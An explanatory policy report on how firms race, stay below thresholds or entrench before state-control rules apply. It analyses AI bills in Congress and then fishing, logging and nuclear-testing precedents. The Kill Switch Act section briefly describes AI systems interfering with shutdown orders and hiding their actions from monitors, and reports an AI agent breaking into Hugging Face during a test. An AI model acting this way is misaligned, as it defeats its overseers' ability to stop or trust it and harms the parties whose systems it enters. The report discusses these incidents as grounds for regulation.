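# Racing to entrench market position before state-control triggers take effect

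## State-control triggers and when it pays to act before them

A state-control trigger is a rule that gives a government power over a company once a stated condition holds. The government may gain the power to halt or direct the company's work, own part of the company, or take it over outright. Until then, the company's owners and managers decide for themselves. Governments have used or threatened such powers in banking, oil and electricity, and since 2025 members of the United States Congress have proposed several for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

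Companies can usually anticipate a trigger. A company that expects to lose control of its product next year may try to finish, sell or distribute as much of it as it can this year. If many AI companies did this, a rule meant to slow a dangerous technology would speed it up until the rule took effect. But a company may instead stop just short of the condition that triggers state control, or decide that a product it might lose is not worth building. Which of these happens depends a good deal on the wording of the rule.

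### Date, size and capability

A date trigger takes effect on a calendar date that anyone can read in the statute. No single company can change that date, but each can adjust its own schedule.

A size trigger depends on a measure of scale, such as a bank's deposits or assets, or an online service's number of users. Several AI proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A company has some control over whether a size trigger ever applies to it, since it can stop growing or buy less compute.

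A capability trigger depends on what a technology can do, such as giving real help to someone designing a biological weapon. Somebody has to test for the capability, and the developer may not know whether a system has it until the system exists. A company can therefore cross a capability threshold by accident, which is much harder to do when the trigger is a date or a sum of money.

Most bills combine these triggers. A size test may determine which companies the rule covers, a date may determine when the rule starts, and an event or capability may determine when the government can act.

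A rule's notice period and any exemption for earlier activity both matter for timing. The notice period runs from when people first expect the rule to when it binds. It can begin long before a legislature votes, because a press conference or a leaked draft is enough for a company to start planning. An exemption for earlier activity, which lawyers call grandfathering, spares whatever a company built, bought or released before a cut-off date.

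### Four bills in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a program for testing advanced AI. Using more than 10^26 operations to train a system would trigger the bill's requirements. Developers of such systems would have to take part in the program and hand over, on request, their code, training data and model weights (the numbers learned in training). A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

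The program must develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence as a system that meets all three of these conditions, or could easily be modified to meet them: it can work on its own for long stretches toward broad goals, it can match or exceed people at most tasks, and it has the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

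The capability trigger in S. 2938 is for a set of proposals. The bill gives the Secretary of Energy no power to take over a company, which would require another law. The secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Enactment could still start a vague notice period, since companies would know that officials were drafting takeover options but not whether anyone would use them.

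The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker Legisletter's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. Sen. Blackburn's office has outlined an Energy Department program of the same name as one section of a wider technology package, so the testing part of the bill could also become law through that package.

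The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Department of Homeland Security, within 90 days of enactment, to make large AI companies keep a working means of shutting their systems down. It would not change who owns the systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It would apply to a company if the computing used to develop its system cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

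The government can order a company to use that means only after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control more generally. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the head of national intelligence, and may then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

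A company could avoid the Kill Switch Act by keeping its strongest model in-house, because the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. These limits could exclude even an incident like the one that prompted the bill, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), that breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

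Only one of the bills would transfer ownership. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Congress on June 18, 2026, would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. The size trigger is $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services", which means developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company over that threshold would double its share count and give the new shares to the Treasury, which would then hold 50 percent of the company, leaving its existing owners with the other half. The bill has no provision for paying them. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60 percent.

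A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares could elect. Its directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety and other stated goals, even against the financial interests of the other owners. Exactly half of the votes is enough to block a decision that needs a majority, but not to pass one. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents blocking as a main purpose and quotes the senator as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

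The tax would apply 90 days after enactment or, for a company that crossed the threshold later, within 90 days of crossing it, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Existing companies get no exemption, and the bill's text blocks several common ways of avoiding the tax. A company that later issued shares would owe a further payment, buybacks would not reduce what it owed, and a company that moved its legal home abroad but kept its American managers and business would still count as American. A firm with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and delaying the split would not help because the tax would still fall due at the deadline. The bill also counts receipts from 2026 onward, so as written, a company that passed $200 million in 2026 could not avoid the tax by shrinking after enactment.

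BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists the bill as S. 4825 and its last action as referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reported that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

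The ban itself is permanent and applies to AI systems based on their capabilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems. Companies that broke the rules would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

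The bill has a second, lower capability threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the threshold gives the leading companies no notice period, because they have already crossed it, and they could comply only by withdrawing or altering products.

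The pause, by contrast, starts on the day of enactment, which nobody knows in advance, and developers' notice period is the time Congress spends on the bill. The pause cannot stop a training run that ends before enactment, so developers have some reason to hurry even without a formal exemption. The charter requirement and the ban on precursor traits could still apply to the finished model, however.

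The Sanders bill had no number when its sponsors released it on September 23. Cappelletti reported for the Associated Press that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

### What is in force

Congress has enacted none of the four bills, and American law contains no takeover trigger for AI companies. S. 4825 comes closest to one, with its half share. S. 2938 would have officials study nationalization, while the other two would let officials halt or forbid systems but leave them privately owned. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

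The prospects for a shutdown law may change in the new Congress. Roll Call and the Associated Press made their judgments before the November election, and Democrats will control the House from January. Broadband Breakfast reported that House Democrats have also chosen Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the chamber. A bill would still have to go through the Senate and the president, and Cappelletti noted that President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. But a company that gave a shutdown law almost no chance in the summer of 2026 has reason to reconsider that estimate.

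The federal government can already stop some AI systems without a trigger. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking capabilities. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) also described abrupt White House restrictions on new models. A company cannot race to act before an order that comes without notice, but it can learn to expect such orders in general and treat them as a business risk.

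### A company with a launch to move

A company that sees a trigger coming has four main responses. It can rush, bringing activity forward into the notice period. It can hold below the line, staying just under a size or capability limit so that the rule never applies, which economists call bunching. It can entrench, gaining users, contracts or assets that make the rule harder to enforce later. Or it can invest less. An example with an invented company, law and figures shows when each response pays.

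The company plans to launch an AI system in month 18. A law that lets the government take control of such systems takes effect in month 12. The system is worth 100 to the company in private hands and 40 under state control. The company can bring the launch forward by m months at a cost of m², so one month costs 1 and six months cost 36. Each extra month costs more than the last because a little overtime may be enough to gain the first, while the sixth may mean skipping tests or launching with known faults.

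Let p be the chance that the government enforces the law against this company. It stands for everything that could stop enforcement, including a court ruling or a change of government. If the company keeps to its plan, it ends up with 100 if the government does not enforce the law and 40 if it does. On average that is worth

100(1 − p) + 40p = 100 − 60p.

Now suppose the law exempts any system launched by month 12. Hurrying by six months costs 36 and leaves the company with 64, whatever the government does later. Because hurrying avoids an expected loss of 60p, it pays when 60p is greater than 36, or when p exceeds 0.6.

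| Chance of enforcement (p) | Value if the company keeps to its plan | Value if it launches six months early under an exemption | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88 | 64 | Keep to the plan |
| 0.4 | 76 | 64 | Keep to the plan |
| 0.6 | 64 | 64 | No difference |
| 0.8 | 52 | 64 | Hurry |
| 1.0 | 40 | 64 | Hurry |

The company will either move the launch forward by six months or not move it at all. Moving it by five months costs 25 and brings it to month 13, which is too late for the exemption. Moving it by seven costs 49 and protects the system no better than six. If companies rush for this reason, launches should cluster just before the cutoff date, and the only launches moved should be those planned for soon after it. With p at 0.8, the expected loss is 48, so a company would pay to move a launch by up to 6.9 months (the square root of 48), but would not move one planned for two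 years after the cutoff.

Without the exemption, the company has no reason to hurry. Launching in month 12 costs it 36, and its system comes under the law anyway. That leaves it with 64 − 60p, which is 36 less than it would get by keeping to the plan, whatever the value of p. It could launch even earlier and sell for a while under its own control, but launching in month 9 already costs 81.

Compensation can also discourage hurrying. Suppose the government pays enough that the system is worth 80 to the company under state control. The company then stands to lose only 20, so it would not spend 36 on hurrying even if enforcement were certain. But a company with a launch planned for month 16 could reach the exemption at a cost of 16, and would still do so if p exceeded 0.8.

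The example simplifies in two ways. The 36 counts only what hurrying costs the company, and leaves out any harm an undertested system does to other people, a problem that models of the AI race address. The example also assumes that state control makes a system worth less. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act dispute this for shutdown powers. In the sponsors' announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their systems will win customers that their competitors cannot. If customers do value an assured off switch, the loss from such a law is smaller than 60 and may be nothing. The argument is harder to extend to a law that takes half the shares without payment.

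### Staying small, digging in or not building

Under a capability trigger, the company can avoid state control by building a weaker system. Suppose a system worth 100 would cross the line and one worth 70 would not. If crossing the line brings state control with probability p, and state control would reduce the stronger system's value by 60, its expected value is 100 − 60p. The weaker system is the better choice when p exceeds 0.5. The launch date stays the same, but the public gets a less capable system, which may be what the lawmakers wanted. Compensation reverses this choice too. If it makes the stronger system worth 80 under state control, that system is worth more than the weaker one whatever the government does, so the company crosses the line.

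The same reasoning applies to a size trigger, sometimes more strongly. Under S. 4825, a company with $199 million in AI receipts would keep all its shares, while a company with $201 million would give up half. The owners of a company just under the threshold would gain from crossing it only if growth eventually more than doubled the company's value. The threshold would therefore deter a business that expects modest growth, but it would only weakly deter a start-up that hopes to grow a hundredfold, and it would not deter companies already far above $200 million.

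Staying below a threshold also works only if the threshold stays the same, and the bills differ widely on this. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could change the 10^26 figure only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the change, so a developer could plan around it for years. S. 4825 would have the Treasury adjust its compute figure every year to keep pace with more efficient training methods. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would rewrite the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and capabilities are among the factors they would have to consider. A company that trimmed a model to stay under one of these changing thresholds could find the same model over it a year later.

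Entrenching lowers p itself. Suppose hospitals and ministries come to depend on the company's system, perhaps making enforcement so awkward that p falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The value of keeping to the plan then rises by 30, from 52 to 82. If an exemption is on offer, the company could also secure 64 by rushing while p is still 0.8. It would prefer to entrench if doing so cost less than 18, the difference between 82 and 64.

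Removing the exemption does not always stop an early launch, because a company can entrench itself without an exemption. The change removes the legal reason to hurry but may leave the political one. Suppose the company must launch by month 12 to gain those users in time. The early launch costs 36 and is worth 30, so the company keeps to its plan. If it had planned to launch in month 17, the early launch would have cost 25, and it would have gone ahead.

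Public ownership could also give the government a reason not to shut a company down, because it would lose any dividends it draws. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy cited a warning from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government cannot remain a neutral regulator of companies in which it holds a stake.

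Now suppose the company has not yet decided whether to build the system, and development will cost 55. Without the law, the project earns 45. With p at 0.8 and no exemption, the finished system is worth 52 on average, so the company drops the project. With an exemption, it can build, rush and keep 64 − 55 = 9. Denying the exemption to prevent a rush can therefore also prevent the investment. Compensation can avoid both problems. If it raises the system's value under state control to 80, the average value is 84, and the company builds the system and launches on schedule.

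The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warned that federal directors appointed under the Sanders stake would slow innovation. Sanders counts the ability to slow AI as a reason for the bill. The two sides disagree much more about whether less investment would be bad than about whether a half share would cause it.

### Telling the responses apart

The four responses leave different traces in the record of earlier triggers. A rush raises activity before the trigger date and lowers it afterward, because much of the early activity would have happened anyway. Looking only at the months before the date can therefore make a change in timing look like a change in the total. When companies hold below a threshold, they cluster just under it and leave a gap just above it, even if the trigger has no set date. Falling investment is harder to see because nobody records the projects that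 companies decided against, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing these companies with similar ones that did not face the rule.

Entrenchment is the hardest to establish. A company that signs up users quickly before a rule arrives may be trying to limit what the government can do, or it may just be selling a popular product in a growing market, and its growth figures would look the same either way. Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents or a burst of effort in the places where enforcement was about to begin.

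## Fishing and logging before conservation limits

Researchers have measured what people did before two conservation limits took effect. The Pacific nation of Kiribati closed a large area of ocean to fishing on a fixed date. In the United States, a law stopped landowners from logging once an endangered woodpecker moved into their trees. Both governments gained the power to halt a profitable activity, though neither took over a company.

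In both cases, people could keep what they took before the limit applied. A fleet could sell tuna caught on the last day before the closure, and regulators could not restore a pine that had already been cut down. The hypothetical AI company described earlier had a legal reason to hurry only if the law exempted systems launched before the cutoff. Fishers and loggers could benefit from hurrying without such an exemption.

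### Fishing in the Phoenix Islands before 2015

The Phoenix Islands Protected Area covers about 408,000 square kilometers of the central Pacific, roughly the size of California. Kiribati had protected it since 2008 but had closed only a small part of it to fishing. Critics accused the country's president, Anote Tong, of misleading the world about how much protection the reserve gave, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *Researchers find that the Phoenix Islands Protected Area did not meaningfully boost tuna numbers*. Closing the whole area was costly because Kiribati drew 30 to 50 percent of its revenue from fishing. Tong gave in to the pressure, and a ban on all commercial fishing took effect on January 1, 2015.

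McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, asked whether fleets fished the area more intensively once they could anticipate the ban. They dated the start of the notice period to September 1, 2013, when Google search data first showed a mention of a possible full closure. By that measure, the fleets had 16 months before the ban took effect.

The fishing records came from Global Fishing Watch, which tracks vessels by satellite and uses algorithms to judge from each boat's movements whether it is fishing. The team added up the hours of fishing per 1,000 square kilometers for each day from January 2012 to December 2016.

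A rise in those hours alone would not have shown a rush, since boats also fish more when fish are plentiful, and nobody could observe the fish stocks directly. The team therefore estimated how much fishing would have taken place without the closure, using the waters around Kiribati's other two island groups, the Line and Gilbert Islands, as a comparison. Boats there fished under the same national rules and mostly for the same species of tuna. The waters were also 500 to 1,000 kilometers away, so boats were less likely to move between the two areas.

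Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If fishing had risen by 15 hours a day in the Phoenix Islands and by 2 hours in the comparison waters, the estimated effect of the coming closure would be the difference, 13 hours a day. This estimate is valid only if fishing would have changed by the same amount in both areas without the coming closure. Nobody can check that directly, but fishing in the two areas followed nearly identical trends from January 2012 to August 2013.

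After that, fishing in the Phoenix Islands rose by 130 percent relative to the comparison waters, where it hardly changed. The gap was statistically significant from late 2013 until the closure, when fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero. McDermott and colleagues calculated that the extra fishing equaled the fishing the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

That figure measures hours of fishing, and the fish may have needed longer to recover. McDermott and colleagues noted that boats were probably already overfishing several of the tuna species, and that a surge can push a stock below the level from which it recovers easily. The weaker protection of 2008 may also have set off an earlier rush, before the satellite data begin. For these reasons the team regarded its estimate as a lower bound.

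The result surprised economists because no one owns the fish. A landowner who expects a ban can cash in an asset that would have kept its value without the ban. But where anyone may fish, boats should already have entered until no profit was left, so news of a closure should not make further trips worthwhile.

McDermott and colleagues suggested three reasons why it might. The fishery may still have been adjusting, with profits left to take. Access was also not fully open, since Kiribati controlled who fished in its waters and an agreement among Pacific countries capped the number of days that purse seiners (boats that circle schools of fish with a net) could work. Finally, fleets that know a patch of ocean well have an advantage there, a little like ownership. The records give this last idea some support, since each fleet's extra fishing was roughly in proportion to its earlier fishing in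 the area, and South Korean vessels led in both periods.

### El Niño as a rival explanation

Within months of the study's online publication in August 2018, Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues published a critical letter, *Unraveling the blue paradox* (2018), arguing that the surge had nothing to do with the closure. They attributed it to a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and pointed out that fishing had surged between 2014 and 2016 in several countries' waters and on the high seas. Most of those places had no upcoming closure that could have prompted boats to fish more.

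The original study had already tested part of this objection. Its comparison waters lay in the same ocean and showed no surge, and the estimate followed the same pattern after the team accounted for sea-surface temperature in each area. Meng went further in a short article for general readers, also titled *The blue paradox*, reporting no evidence that temperature, fishing costs or fish prices explained the extra fishing and concluding that a race to beat the closure was the only possible explanation left.

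That conclusion is too strong. The study had no cost or price data detailed enough to compare the two areas, so the team argued that prices could not have diverged much because boats in both places caught the same species and sold them on the same world markets. This argument is reasonable for prices, but it does not show where the fish were.

El Niño moves warm water eastward across the Pacific, and skipjack tuna tend to follow it. The Gilbert Islands lie west of the Phoenix Islands, and the Line Islands lie east. An eastward shift could have reduced fishing around the Gilbert Islands and increased it around the Line Islands, leaving the total for the comparison area flat while fishing surged around the Phoenix Islands in the middle. Controlling for local surface temperature would not fully capture fish moving thousands of kilometers. Separate results for the two comparison island groups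 would be a better test.

The timing favors McDermott and colleagues' explanation. The gap between the two areas opened in late 2013, while the El Niño reached full strength only in 2015, after the closure. However, the Pacific began to warm during 2014, so El Niño could still account for some of the later, larger part of the surge. The collapse in fishing after January 2015 is consistent with both explanations, because the ban would have stopped the fishing whatever caused the surge.

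A smaller closure in the Atlantic shows that good fishing can look like a rush to beat a deadline. President Barack Obama created the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument off New England on September 15, 2016, and most commercial fishing there had to stop on November 14. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* (Lynham, 2022) found that several tuna boats entered the monument during those two months, some of them to fish. No tuna boat had fished there in the same weeks of 2014 or 2015, so a comparison with those years would have suggested a rush.

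Lynham then looked at the waters just outside the monument, which were not about to close, and found a matching rise in activity. Fishing was good in the region that fall. Relative to nearby waters, activity inside the monument was slightly lower after the announcement than before, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

This result does not show that fleets ignore closures in general. The tuna boats did more than 99 percent of their fishing outside the monument, so they had little to lose from the ban. The squid and mackerel boats had even less to lose, and the two months fell outside their main seasons in the area. Fleets in the Phoenix Islands stood to lose a much larger and more valuable area, and had eight times as long to act.

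The surge in the Phoenix Islands was therefore real, but its cause is uncertain. The announcement probably explains some of it, given how early the gap opened, but the evidence does not rule out a large role for El Niño. The figures of 130 percent and a year and a half are best read as measures of the whole surge, which may be much larger than the effect of the announcement.

The study's global estimate is even weaker, because McDermott and colleagues assumed that every new reserve would set off the same surge as this one. They calculated that the share of the world's fisheries suffering from overfishing could rise temporarily from 65 to 72 percent if countries announced enough reserves to cover 30 percent of the ocean.

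Even if the rush was as large as estimated, the ban needed only a year and a half to offset the extra fishing. Meng judged that the reserve had done more good than harm, because the ban had already lasted longer than that. In November 2021, almost seven years after the ban began, Kiribati announced that it would reopen the area. Saving Seafood's *Kiribati moves to open Phoenix Islands Protected Area to fishing* (2021) reported that the government was doing so because demand for its fishing permits had fallen by 8 percent since the closure.

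Research led by John Hampton of the Pacific Community, a regional intergovernmental body, found that the ban did not meaningfully increase tuna numbers, Global Seafood Alliance reported. Hampton, who had also signed the letter by Hanich and colleagues, explained in FiskerForum's *Questioning the effectiveness of MPAs in conserving tuna stocks* that tuna range widely and that boats shut out of one area move to the waters next to it. Boats can also move into an area before it closes, so some of the surge may have been fishing that would otherwise have taken place elsewhere in the Pacific. In that case, the damage to the tuna as a whole would be smaller than the local figures suggest.

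### Cutting pines before the woodpecker arrives

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a listed animal, and federal regulators have defined harm to include serious damage to its habitat. For a private landowner, the limits on logging begin when the animal moves in, rather than on a set date. An owner with pines that would suit the red-cockaded woodpecker, but no woodpeckers, may cut the trees at any time, even if the birds live in identical trees next door.

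Owners could keep the limits from ever applying by cutting their pines before the trees were old enough to attract red-cockaded woodpeckers. The birds dig their nest holes in living pines, usually more than 70 years old, although they will use trees of 40 to 70 years when they cannot find older ones. They feed in pines as young as 30. Cutting early resembles a company staying below a size threshold, with the age of the trees in place of the company's size. It also resembles a rush to act before a limit applies, because the owner harvests sooner.

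Federal guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the lost timber income at $30,000 to $200,000 per colony, and the government paid no compensation.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, set out the owner's choice in a short model. Let γ be the chance that woodpeckers move in and δ the chance that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the law, finds them. The timber is worth B if the owner can cut it. If the owner cannot, the land is worth a smaller amount A from permitted uses such as collecting pine needles for garden mulch. Cutting early costs C, mostly in lost growth. The owner does better by cutting early when

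γδ(B − A) > C.

If a colony would cost an owner $100,000 and there is a 20 percent chance that one arrives and is detected, the owner gains by cutting early whenever doing so costs less than $20,000. An AI company under an exemption makes the same calculation, with γδ as the chance of enforcement.

Cutting early cost many owners very little. Lueck and Michael noted that a business growing southern pine only for timber would cut it at 30 to 35 years anyway, before woodpeckers would normally nest in it. Owners who kept older trees did so partly for hunting or scenery, and they earned more from timber by cutting sooner. The law therefore gave the strongest incentive to cut early to the owners whose land was most useful to the woodpecker.

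Lueck and Michael tested the model with Forest Service surveys of randomly chosen plots in North Carolina. They kept the 1,199 privately owned plots of pine or mixed forest in the part of the state where the birds could live. Surveyors had visited each plot in 1984 or 1985 and again in 1989 or 1990, and owners had cut 385 of them in between. The trees were about 48 years old on average when cut.

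Lueck and Michael then counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. More colonies nearby meant a higher chance that woodpeckers would move in. They compared plots with many and few colonies nearby, adjusting for the age, species and value of the trees, soil quality and the type of owner.

Owners near many woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut. The table gives the estimated chance that an owner cut a plot during the study period, using the 15-mile count. The right-hand column is typical of the Sandhills, the region of the state with the most woodpeckers.

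| Age of the trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

For 50-year-old trees, the difference between no colonies and 171 is 6.8 percentage points. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees younger than owners near only a few, by 2.5 years on the 10-mile count and 3.3 years on the 15-mile count. Lueck and Michael thought it more likely that a few owners had changed their plans a great deal than that everyone had cut slightly sooner. If one owner in ten switched from cutting at 70 years to 40, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner who became well known for fighting the law, had shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

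The statistical evidence is fairly modest. The effect was too small to distinguish from chance on the 5-mile count, where the risk to owners should have been greatest. Lueck and Michael suggested that some of the closest plots were already under logging limits, which would have hidden early cutting nearby, but they could not identify which ones. They also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Several of their main estimates would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent standard in a test that allowed for either direction.

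The study also compares different places at the same time, so anything else distinctive about the Sandhills could be mistaken for an effect of the woodpecker. It used one average timber price for the whole region and had no data on the distance from each plot to a mill. If plots near woodpeckers were also closer to mills, their owners would have had a reason to cut more that was unrelated to the bird.

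The evidence of motive is better for logging than for fishing, where McDermott and colleagues could not measure what captains expected. In 1996 the National Association of Home Builders published a guide to the Endangered Species Act for developers. Lueck and Michael quote its advice that the surest way to avoid trouble was to keep land unfit for protected species, which the guide called the "scorched earth" technique. The guide shows that a national trade group understood the incentive and recommended acting on it. It cannot show why a particular forest owner cut trees in 1987, because it was written for builders and came out after the study period.

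Lueck and Michael estimated that owners cut 5,090 to 15,144 extra acres of mature pine in the southern coastal plain, which includes the Sandhills, from 1984 to 1990. This was 0.5 to 1.6 percent of the private pine there that was old enough for the birds to use. Most of the extra cutting was in the Sandhills, where it removed roughly 2 to 6 percent.

These percentages understate the loss to the woodpecker. Under ideal conditions, the extra acreage in the Sandhills could have housed 21 to 67 colonies, in a region with only 84 colonies on private land in the early 1980s. Lueck and Michael could not say whether the law had reduced the bird's habitat overall, because the law also kept owners from logging where woodpeckers already lived, and nobody knows how much of that forest they would otherwise have cut.

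### Safe-harbor agreements

The government took two steps that weakened the incentive to cut early. In 1992 the Fish and Wildlife Service drafted guidance that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995 it introduced safe-harbor agreements, under which an owner promises to protect the woodpeckers already on the land and the government promises not to add restrictions if more arrive.

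In the model, the 1992 guidance reduced B − A, the amount an owner stood to lose. A safe-harbor agreement goes further and removes the loss that any new birds would cause. An owner with two colonies who signs an agreement must look after those two, but can let the other pines grow old without risking the right to cut them later.

An exemption for earlier activity rewards people for doing more before the cutoff date. A safe-harbor agreement instead fixes a landowner's duties at their present level, even if more birds later settle on the land, so the owner gains nothing by logging early. In exchange, the government gives up the power to restrict logging to protect those additional birds.

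Lueck and Michael expected the two changes to reduce early cutting but not end it. They could not test this because their data stop in 1990. If early cutting did become rare later in the decade, safe-harbor agreements would be only one possible cause. A decline that began before 1995 would suggest the new acreage rule was responsible, and a decline among owners who never signed an agreement would suggest that safe harbor was not the cause. A decline caused by either change would be good for the birds. But the owners most worried about woodpeckers might already have cut their old pines, leaving fewer to cut, which would be bad for the birds.

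The incentive is also different on public land, which had 3,725 of the 4,694 known colonies in 1995. A private owner who cuts early keeps the money and escapes the limits. National forest managers do not keep the proceeds, and federal agencies have their own legal duty to conserve endangered species. Logging limits should therefore reduce harvests on public land without first causing a rush. A study of private owners alone can show that a trigger backfired on them, but it does not measure the law's effect where most of the woodpeckers lived.

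### Rushing on a proposal

A proposed rule can cause a rush even if it never becomes law, provided that enough people think it might pass and can act quickly and cheaply. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that after North Carolina regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in the late 1990s, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much within a few months as they normally would in a year. The report had no comparison area, but ordinary changes in the weather or the economy are unlikely to explain an increase of that size. McDermott and colleagues point out that calls for stricter gun laws after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting led to a surge in gun sales, and the Senate went on to reject the main federal proposals.

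Economists call the same reasoning in climate policy the "green paradox". If the owners of coal, oil and gas expect strict limits on carbon emissions, they may extract and sell more now, which would speed up the warming that the limits were meant to slow. McDermott and colleagues list climate policy, along with land development and water use, among the areas in which researchers have observed people acting ahead of a rule. The size of the effect is harder to predict than the direction of the incentive. A mine or oil field can raise its output only as far as its equipment allows, and extra supply lowers the price for every producer. Expected limits also make new mines and wells less attractive, which reduces later output. Oil companies under threat of state takeover face a similar choice between pumping faster and investing less. The woodpecker case suggests that a rush is most likely when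 acting early costs almost nothing. A landowner can cut a mature pine ten years early with a chainsaw, but an oil company would need new wells to extract an extra ten years' worth of oil, and those wells may not pay for themselves before the limits arrive.

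## Nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit

On July 3, 1974, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Neither country was to test a nuclear weapon underground with a force above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT, from March 31, 1976, almost 21 months later. Unlike fishing fleets and landowners, who had to respond to limits imposed by a government, the two superpowers were setting their own limits, and American officials asked for the delay so that they could use it.

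The treaty covered only large underground tests because the two governments could not agree on how to police small ones. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, underwater and in space. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), an official American summary, explains that many underground explosions look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted on-site inspections under any complete ban, and the Soviet Union refused them. Above 150 kilotons, each country could tell an explosion from an earthquake without entering the other's territory, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976).

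### Asking for 18 months

Ernest Graves was an Army general at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that developed and tested American warheads. In an oral history, he recalled that the first proposal he heard of was a limit of 50 kilotons. The weapons laboratories concluded that a limit that low would seriously hamper their work on better designs. A warhead that delivers the same force at half the weight can be carried by a smaller, cheaper missile. Graves credited his side's efforts with raising the limit to 150 kilotons.

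William Hyland, a former aide to Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, Henry Kissinger, remembered the bargaining differently. He said that the military had wanted 600 kilotons and that the number came down first to 200 and then to 150. Graves may have been describing an earlier stage of the discussion, but his memory is the only source for the figure of 50.

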